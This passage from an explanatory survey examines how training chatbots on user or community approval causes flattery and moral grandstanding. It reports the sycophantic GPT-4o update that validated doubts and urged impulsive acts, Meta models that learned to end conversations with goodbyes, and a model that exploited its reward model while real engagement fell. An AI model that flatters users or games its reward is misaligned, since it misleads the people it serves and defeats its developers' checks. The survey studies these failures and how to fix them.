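GPT-4o-mini played both audiences, so the models may have learned to produce text that GPT-4o-mini tends to choose. The current version of the paper includes a test with people, but only for sales. Participants chose the trained Llama model's pitch over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% in simulation. The statistical test treated every choice as independent, although 38 people made about 24 choices each, so the result is somewhat less certain than it appears. The paper did not test the populist statements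 on real voters. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims.

Models can also be trained on real reactions. In *RLNVR*, Krishnan and Evans (2025) built a prototype that rewards a model for writing posts similar to successful ones on the social network Bluesky, but they left a full evaluation for later.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of training on users' approval is an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

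OpenAI believes the update weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery, by adding a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with other changes.

A simple calculation shows how that can happen even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose the main reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the click reward gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the click reward has weight w, the total for each answer is

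(1 − w) × main reward + w × click reward

When the weight w is 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.70 and the flattering answer scores 0.58. When w is 0.4, the frank answer scores 0.60 and the flattering answer scores 0.66. The flattering answer scores higher once w passes one third. A small increase in one weight can therefore reverse which answer the model learns to give, even if nobody decides that flattery is good. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI hasn't published its own weights.

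The update also did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and people seemed to like it in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for flattery, and the company trusted the users' reactions. The trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on the same kind of evidence as the new reward. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up clicks will look better in a test that counts them. OpenAI has since said that it is adding tests for flattery and will treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch even when user trials look good.

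OpenAI's account doesn't isolate the effect of the clicks, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. The company called its explanation an early assessment. Memory can encourage flattery without any new training. When Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) placed a matching user profile in front of questions to 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, the models wrongly agreed with the user about 7 percentage points more often.

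### Hearts and goodbyes

Han and colleagues' work on Meta's chatbot came closer to isolating the effect of users' approval. They trained three versions of a model, varying only the weight on predicted Love reactions, and randomly assigned each user to one version. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on Love reward | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
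|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because users react to so few messages, the 28% increase amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Optimizing for hearts made the model more cheerful with all users. It also used more exclamation marks and scored lower on helpfulness and safety.

The model with the highest weight on the Love reward also learned to say goodbye, and sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Hearts tended to come at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one in the training data. Both models trained with the Love reward also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question. Most of these questions were probably polite offers such as "How can I help you further?",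 so the drop doesn't prove that the models produced fewer requests for facts.

The reward model also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since users seldom send a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward instead. Frank answers to users who are in the wrong could also get low scores for the same reason.

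The experiment shows that training on users' approval can change a model's tone and reinforce empty habits. Han and colleagues didn't test whether the models agreed more often with users who were wrong. But Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and people who want to hear that they were right in a quarrel may well turn to a chatbot for relationship support.

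### User reactions as a secondary signal

Meta's developers gave such reactions a smaller role in *CharacterFlywheel*, which covers 15 versions of the model behind the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their main reward came from trained annotators, who read or held conversations and chose the more engaging of two replies. Other models predicted user behavior, such as whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or click thumbs-up, but the developers used these two predictions only to help rank candidate replies.

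One reason was that users click thumbs-up more often in some kinds of chat than in others. A model trained to predict clicks can therefore do well by recognising romantic role-play, for instance, without judging the reply. Scott and Roberts found a similar shortcut with community names. The click models also gave too much weight to whether the user had been happy earlier in the conversation, which is weak evidence of the latest reply's quality.

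Relying on annotators didn't remove the risk of exploitation. The main reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time on conversations with users, an unusually large margin, but only 43.7% of the time on internal conversations. In a live test of the new version, the developers' measure of engagement per active user fell 2.9%. The model had learned to produce responses that scored well on the reward model instead of responses that users liked. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

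The researchers also found that correcting a reward may not be enough to stop the behavior it encouraged. In one experiment, they removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so that emojis could no longer raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during training, because the model being trained copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. A developer who removes the reward for flattery could face a similar problem if the training conversations already contain a lot of it.

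Over the 15 versions, the share of replies with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%, and the share with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. This could mean the characters' moral advice got better, because they were lecturing users less, or worse, because they were less willing to tell users they were wrong. The developers' measurements don't distinguish between the two.

Engagement was also the aim throughout. Seven of the eight versions released to the public increased it, by as much as 19.4% on one measure. The annotators were choosing the more engaging reply rather than the fairer one, so replacing users with annotators made the reward harder to exploit but did not make it a measure of careful judgment.

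### Arena votes

Public "arenas" collect users' approval as comparisons. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a user submits a prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The user can choose one, call a tie or reject both, and learns the models' names only after voting, according to *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026). The site turns the votes into a public ranking and has released many of the votes for research. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) used a released set of 135,634 votes from April to July 2025.

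Arena votes tend to favour long answers with plenty of formatting. Formatting could affect many votes because the two answers being compared often differ in it. In the arena data that *Feedback Forensics* (2025) examined, one answer had more structured formatting than the other in 71% of pairs, compared with 20% in PRISM, a dataset about people's values. Arena voters didn't actively favour polite answers or answers that raised ethical considerations. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) found that these voters tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content.

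Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested separately whether flattery sways the voters, since none of this shows that it does. They used a language model to find claims in users' messages, decide whether each claim was valid, and rate how far each answer agreed with it. They took the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user's claim and subtracted the percentage in which it agreed less. The table gives this gap in percentage points for Arena and two other datasets.

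| Claim in the user's message | Chatbot Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak. In about half of the Arena pairs, both answers agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference was for agreeing with valid claims, where agreement is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore reject the simple explanation that human feedback teaches flattery because people generally like agreement.

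The last row matters most for moral advice. These figures suggest that if the woman in the spiteful version of the expenses example wrote that she had been right to report her colleague, Arena voters would tend to prefer the answer that agreed with her. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, who only imagined that they had written the requests, preferred agreement much less strongly. Community Alignment's annotators, recruited in five countries for a study of differing values, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

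A real stake in the answer may explain the difference, but the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions. Many people on Arena are probably testing models rather than asking about their own lives, which could weaken the effect of a personal stake. The +23.4 gap is also less precise than it looks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues reported results for any group with more than 100 pairs, and if this group barely passed that cutoff, chance alone could move the gap by about 13 points in either direction.

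### Evidence for flattery and for display

These results give more support to the worry that training on users' approval makes models flatter them than to the worry that training on onlookers' approval makes models show off. OpenAI's model became more flattering after the company began rewarding it for users' clicks, and Arena's voters show the preference that would produce such a change in moral conversations. No published experiment has trained the same model with and without users' clicks and then measured how often each version sides with people who are in the wrong.

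When the approval comes from onlookers, the only measured increase in anything like moral display is the populist language in *Moloch's Bargain*, where a language model played the onlookers. Scott and Roberts used real votes but didn't measure display. Their Falcon models became less flattering, as one might expect if strangers don't want to see the asker flattered, but LLaMA became more flattering. The GPT-4o update is therefore poor evidence that Reddit's voters reward grandstanding. It is also a poor reason to replace thumbs-up clicks with karma, since the change could reduce flattery but increase moral display.

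One experiment could test both worries. Researchers would ask users to describe real conflicts, including some in which independent judges who heard both sides blamed the user. Each user would choose between several replies, and strangers would choose between the same replies without seeing the user's choice. The researchers would then train a separate reward model on each group's choices and use each one to tune a copy of the same language model. If both worries are right, the copy trained on users' choices will more often excuse people who were at fault, and the copy trained on strangers' choices will more often condemn someone before asking for the facts.

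## Correcting the signal or choosing another

A developer who finds flattery or moral display in a model trained on votes can keep using the votes. The problem may arise partly because the training set mixes communities with different tastes without recording which one each vote came from. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) restored that information by putting the community's name in front of every question.

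### Naming the community

They collected about 1.37 million preference pairs from 187 Reddit communities about finance, science, history, politics, or gender and sexuality. They used SHP's timing rule and required the preferred comment to have at least twice the other's score. They then tuned Llama 2 7B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. After this training, a user can request a reply that a particular community would upvote by putting its name, such as "r/Conservative", before a question about immigration. If the training pairs did not include community names, opposite labels from two communities would partly cancel out, or the model would favor the preferences of the community with more pairs.

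GPT-4 then guessed which of two replies would get more upvotes in a given community. It chose the new model's reply over that of a model tuned without community names 55% of the time for gender and sexuality and 62% for history, with the other subjects in between. The new model had learned to use the name, because its replies did worse when it was given a random community's name instead of the right one. The difference was clearest in politics, where replies written under a random name won only 41% of the time.

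People made the same kind of guess about replies for eight communities. They favoured the new model 46.5% of the time and the ordinary one 37.1%, and called the rest ties. The largest gap was on r/Conservative (50.6% against 27.6%), while the history results were mixed. Only 58% of the judges visited the community they were judging for even occasionally, so their guesses are a rough substitute for its members' votes.

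This result seems to conflict with Scott and Roberts's, since giving their reward model each comment's community and posting time made one tuned model worse. But their labels could depend on the community regardless of what the comment said. In Kumar and colleagues' data, both comments in a pair come from the same thread, so the community's name alone can't favour either one. The name helps only if it changes how the model processes the text.

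The method gives up any common standard. If a community upvotes denunciation, the model learns to denounce when given that community's name. Kumar and colleagues warn about echo chambers, and about members whose views differ from their community's majority. The method is also hard to apply to moral advice, because someone asking a chatbot about a quarrel hasn't named a community. The developer must choose one or guess it from what the user has said, and with a good guess the model could end up telling each user what their own side would applaud.

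### Adding edited pairs

A developer can also add pairs that train the reward model not to reward certain features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

They first measured how much reward models relied on each feature. A language model rewrote answers to add the feature, then rewrote them again to remove it, so the two versions differed mainly in that feature. Three people chose between the versions of each answer, for 100 answers per feature. On average, four reward models disagreed with the majority of the three people in 39.4% of cases.

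To correct the signal, Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing preference pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. They kept the winning answer as it was. Training on these new pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena, lowered the average disagreement to 32.5% and left scores on RewardBench almost unchanged. The effect varied by feature.

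| Feature | Change in disagreement with people, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The rise in disagreement on flattery, from 40.6% to 44.4%, is less bad than it looks. The reward models already chose the flattering version less often than people did, and the new pairs made them choose it even less. This moved them further from human preferences because people are fairly tolerant of flattery. A developer who wants frank moral advice might welcome the change, and should measure it against a standard other than human preference.

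The same technique could target outrage. A language model could add "Thieves like him disgust me" to the careful reply about the expenses, keep its question about a warning, and label the version without the insult as better. The reasoning in the two versions would match more closely than in the training pairs in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, which also differed in whatever had made one answer lose originally. Both versions should go through the rewriting model, or the reward model may learn to recognise edited text instead of outrage. The training set also needs cases where the facts justify strong condemnation, so that the reward model doesn't learn that a mild answer is always better.

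### When one bias replaces another

A correction that removes the bias it targets may still cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in the response. They did four training runs each with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strong penalty |
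|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The penalty made the answers shorter, as intended, but it also left the model more confident and less accurate on TriviaQA. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the correction a success. Training without the penalty left both confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes.

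A length penalty probably makes a model sound more confident because it discourages hedges such as "I'm not certain, but", which add words. Reward models tend to give high scores to the more confident text that remains, so training can still raise the reward by making responses more confident.

The same could happen if a developer penalizes outrage. This is an inference, since Lamparth and colleagues didn't study moral display. A model could drop "disgust" and write, "As someone who has always put honesty first, I find it sad that anyone would excuse this." The sentence is calm and polite, but it still presents the writer as virtuous and contains no questions about the facts.

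Whether sanctimony of this kind grows depends partly on how it relates to outrage in the model's ordinary replies. In this kind of training, the ideal result multiplies the probability of each response by exp(reward/β), where β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Suppose β is 1, and both features follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The average amount of sanctimony then changes by

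w_S + c × w_O

where w_S and w_O are the rewards for sanctimony and outrage, and c is the correlation between them before training. The same formula with w_S and w_O swapped gives the change in outrage. The table uses invented numbers. Both rewards start at 1, and the correction cuts the reward for outrage to 0.

| Correlation before training | Outrage, uncorrected | Outrage, corrected | Sanctimony, uncorrected | Sanctimony, corrected |
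|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (replies tend to have one or the other) | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| +0.5 (the two tend to occur together) | +1.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | +1.0 |

If outrage and sanctimony are alternatives, removing the reward for outrage doubles the rise in sanctimony, but if they occur together, it reduces both. A developer can estimate the correlation between them by rating a sample of the starting model's replies before choosing a penalty.

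Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably tell a real correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. This is because the tuned model writes new text, which may differ from the test set in the respects that matter. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on correcting such biases reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it. The results of Bharadwaj and colleagues on fixed pairs have the same limit, since they don't show what a chatbot trained with the corrected reward model would write.

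The remedy is to use the corrected reward model in a short training run, or to have it choose the best of several responses, and then examine the output. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and repeating the test with a second starting model from a different family. For moral advice, a developer should add separate ratings for outrage, sanctimony and careful judgment. Even these checks could miss a substitute that nobody thought to measure.

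A penalty on length might favour responses that take the user's side. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses from eight models to posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In the Llama experiment, however, the length penalty had no clear effect on flattery.

### Votes on quality and agreement

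Correcting votes afterwards is hard partly because a single vote can combine several judgments. On LessWrong, a forum whose members prize careful reasoning, readers can vote separately on whether they want to see more comments like this one and whether they agree with it. Only the first vote affects the comment's position and its author's karma, so a reader can promote a good argument and still reject its conclusion. The Effective Altruism Forum, a related site, has adopted the same system.

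A dataset builder could use the agreement vote to correct the quality vote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one comment scores 30 for quality and 40 for agreement, and another scores 24 and −6. The first ranks higher on quality alone. But if comments with that much agreement usually score 35 for quality, the first is 5 points below the usual score. If comments with slight disagreement usually score 5, the second is 19 points above it. Ranking by the difference from the usual score would favour arguments that readers valued despite disagreeing with them.

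That correction suits moral arguments better than factual questions, where agreement may be the best evidence that an answer is correct. It also depends on voters making the two judgments separately, and the two scores tend to rise and fall together on both forums. Some of this correlation is harmless, because a comment with more readers collects more votes of both kinds. But some users say they would nearly always vote the same way on both, and others find it tiring to make two decisions per comment. Votes from established members also count for more, so a high score may come from only a few people.

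### Deltas

Members of r/changemyview can give a comment a "delta" if it changed their mind. According to *Winning Arguments* (2016), the person who posted the original opinion replies with the symbol Δ and explains how and why their view changed, and a bot confirms the award. Other readers can give deltas too, but researchers often count only the original poster's.

A delta is a user's approval, like a thumbs-up in a chatbot, but it rewards nearly the opposite behavior because the poster gives it to someone who argued against them. If the woman in the expenses example posted that she had been right to report her colleague, a reply that asked whether anyone had warned him might earn a delta for changing her mind, but one that merely praised her couldn't.

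In the political and social threads examined in *The language of opinion change on social media* (2022), 38,165 of about 3.7 million comments, or roughly 1%, received a delta. The rest make poor negative examples because the posters may never have read them. But posters replied to 504,550 of these comments without giving a delta, and a reply is good evidence that the poster saw the comment. A dataset builder could reduce much of the exposure problem by pairing comments that received deltas with these replied-to comments. About 7% of the comments in the combined group have a delta.

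Na and DeDeo (2022), in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, compared deltas with upvotes across 5.8 million comments on r/changemyview. They grouped words and phrases that tend to occur together into six styles of argument, then checked how comments dominated by each style did on both measures. On average, 1.35% of comments earned a delta and the mean score was 2.84.

| Main style of argument | Change in chance of a delta | Change in score |
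|---|---|---|
| Causes and examples | +23.0% | +0.19 |
| Personal experience | +19.7% | +0.29 |
| Probabilities ("more likely", "quite possible") | +15.4% | No clear change |
| Definitions | −18.5% | −0.14 |
| Challenging a point's relevance | −19.4% | −0.10 |
| Proof and certainty | −20.2% | −0.24 |

Deltas and upvotes mostly favour the same styles. The exception is arguments about probabilities, which changed people's minds more often but earned no extra upvotes. The increase was small, from 1.35% to about 1.56%, and in threads about morality it was too small to distinguish from chance. On LessWrong, Na and DeDeo found that comments arguing from probabilities scored 0.37 points lower, against an average of 3.53, so even a forum that values careful reasoning may undervalue such language.

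A delta shows that a comment changed someone's mind, but a moving anecdote or a confident mistake can do that too. Personal stories did well by both measures. Yet the users who changed minds most reliably tended to write impersonally about causes, examples and probabilities, which is closer to careful judgment. Deltas also come from people who volunteered to have their views challenged. A chatbot trained on deltas might become good at changing minds, including those of people who were already right, so a developer should check the accuracy of the winning arguments before using them as labels.

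### Bridging scores

In a political dispute, the vote total partly reflects which side turned up. Community Notes, the system on X that lets users add context to posts, tries to remove this effect. Users rate whether a note is helpful, and the system predicts each rating as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generously user u rates in general, and i_n is how helpful note n is to people regardless of their side. In the last term, which accounts for partisanship, f_u is the user's position on the main divide between raters, f_n is the note's lean, and their product is positive when the note leans the user's way. The system estimates these numbers from the ratings, without asking anyone which party they support, and evaluates the note by i_n, its bridging score.

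Suppose two notes each receive 100 ratings, with "helpful" counted as 1 and "unhelpful" as 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, let μ be 0.5, let every i_u be 0, and let f_u be 1 for users on one side and −1 for users on the other.

| | Partisan favourite | Note both sides like |
|---|---|---|
| First side: helpful ratings | 76 of 80 (95%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Second side: helpful ratings | 2 of 20 (10%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
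| All helpful ratings | 78% | 70% |
| Net score | 56 | 40 |
| Lean, f_n | 0.425 | 0 |
| Bridging score, i_n | 0.025 | 0.20 |

For the partisan note, the predictions must satisfy 0.5 + i_n + f_n = 0.95 and 0.5 + i_n − f_n = 0.10. Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.025. The first side's extra turnout raises the net score but not the bridging score, which in this example depends only on each side's approval rate. A preference label based on net scores would mark the partisan note as better, and switching to bridging scores would reverse that label.

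*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes using this score to train language models. A model would write a note, a reward model would predict how different types of users would rate it, and the i_n calculated from those predictions would be the reward. It also suggests rewarding notes that try a new style or framing, so that the model doesn't just copy what has worked before. Developers would need to keep collecting real ratings, since the model could learn to exploit the predicted ones.

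The formula has no term for truth. If 90% of each side rates a false note as helpful, the note gets a bridging score of 0.40. If only 20% of each side rates the correction as helpful, the correction gets −0.30. A prejudice that both sides share can also score well. Bridging would penalize an insult aimed at one party's voters, but it could reward an angry reply denouncing an expenses cheat, because people on the left and the right may enjoy it equally.

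Developers also can't calculate bridging scores from Reddit's public data, which show a total but not who voted. They would have to recruit raters or use a site that publishes individual ratings, as Community Notes does.

### Written criteria

Instead of inferring a standard from votes, a developer can write one down. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, turned the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, a long statement of how they should behave, into a rubric of 329 separate criteria. One covers overstating certainty and another covers excessively harsh feedback. A language model scores a response on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum:

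reward = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Each s is a score and each w is the weight the developer gives it. If a rubric had two criteria, asking for missing facts (weight 1) and attacking someone's character (weight −1), the careful reply about the expenses might score 3 and 0, for a reward of 3. The angry reply might score 0 and 4, for a reward of −4. Anyone who objects to the result can see which criterion produced it.

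Gaebler and colleagues had three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, rank responses with the constitution as a guide. To find starting weights for 89 criteria that mattered in their experiments, they calculated which weights best predicted each model's rankings. Gemma's weight for flattery was positive, although the constitution explicitly discourages flattery. Qwen's was near zero and GPT-OSS's was negative. Gemma's preference would have been hard to notice in an ordinary reward model, but here it was one number that the researchers could change.

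Flattery is hard to judge from one response, because a model may agree with a user who is right. The researchers therefore compared each response with new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed, and scored how much the substance changed. To test the trained models, they asked each one to rate the same text from 1 to 5 after the user said they liked or disliked it.

Penalizing flattery substantially reduced the difference between those ratings in all three models. The training used poems and math solutions, but the improvement carried over to arguments. Strong penalties made the models less sensitive to the user's opinion than the existing models they were compared with, though some sensitivity remained. The test didn't involve personal conflicts, so it gives only indirect evidence about how a model would answer a user who asks whether they behaved badly.

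The rubric also limited the effect of biased labels. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, but models trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric could record that a response treated men and women differently but not which of them it favoured, so it could not directly reward the stereotype.

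This suggests a way to keep votes while restricting what a model can learn from them. In one version, the researchers required desirable behaviours to have weights of zero or more and undesirable ones to have weights of zero or less. A developer could fit weights to Reddit votes under the same restriction. Votes would then affect how much a clear explanation matters compared with a warm tone, but they could never make contempt count in a reply's favour.

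Written criteria can also fail. A model rewarded for asking about missing facts may add "Had anyone warned him?" to every answer, even where the question is irrelevant. A polished but sanctimonious answer will pass if no criterion covers sanctimony. Scoring errors also let some flattering responses through, even when the penalty for flattery is large. Gaebler and colleagues trained their models on the best of a fixed set of responses, which gives a model less opportunity to exploit the reward than reinforcement learning does.

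Someone must still choose the criteria and their weights. In the same experiments, changing two weights moved the models' political arguments towards liberal or conservative positions. The method can't determine which direction is right, or how much mercy a colleague who cheated on his expenses deserves. Gaebler and colleagues make the same point about priorities in general. The advantage over votes is that a developer can publish the choice, and people who disagree can point to the weight they would change.

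### Matching the signal to the task

The table gives a starting point for each task. Any signal from public votes still needs the earlier checks on timing and exposure, and a vote filter for moral text also needs the audit for moral display.

| Task | Signal to try first | Known failure | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual help | Automatic tests or expert labels; votes where readers can test the answer themselves | A popular answer is wrong | Have experts judge a sample without seeing the scores |
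| Tone | Votes with the community named, plus edited pairs for a specific fault | The model learns the community's prejudices along with its style | Change the community's name and see whether the facts or the verdict change too |
| Moral advice about a personal conflict | Written criteria, with deltas as additional evidence | Token questions, sanctimony, or a fault that the criteria omit | Tell the same conflict from each side, then rate the tuned model's replies for display and care separately |
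| Moral advice on a politically divided question | Bridging scores, with written criteria for accuracy and fairness | Both sides share an error or a prejudice | Check the facts independently and consult the people whom the advice would affect |
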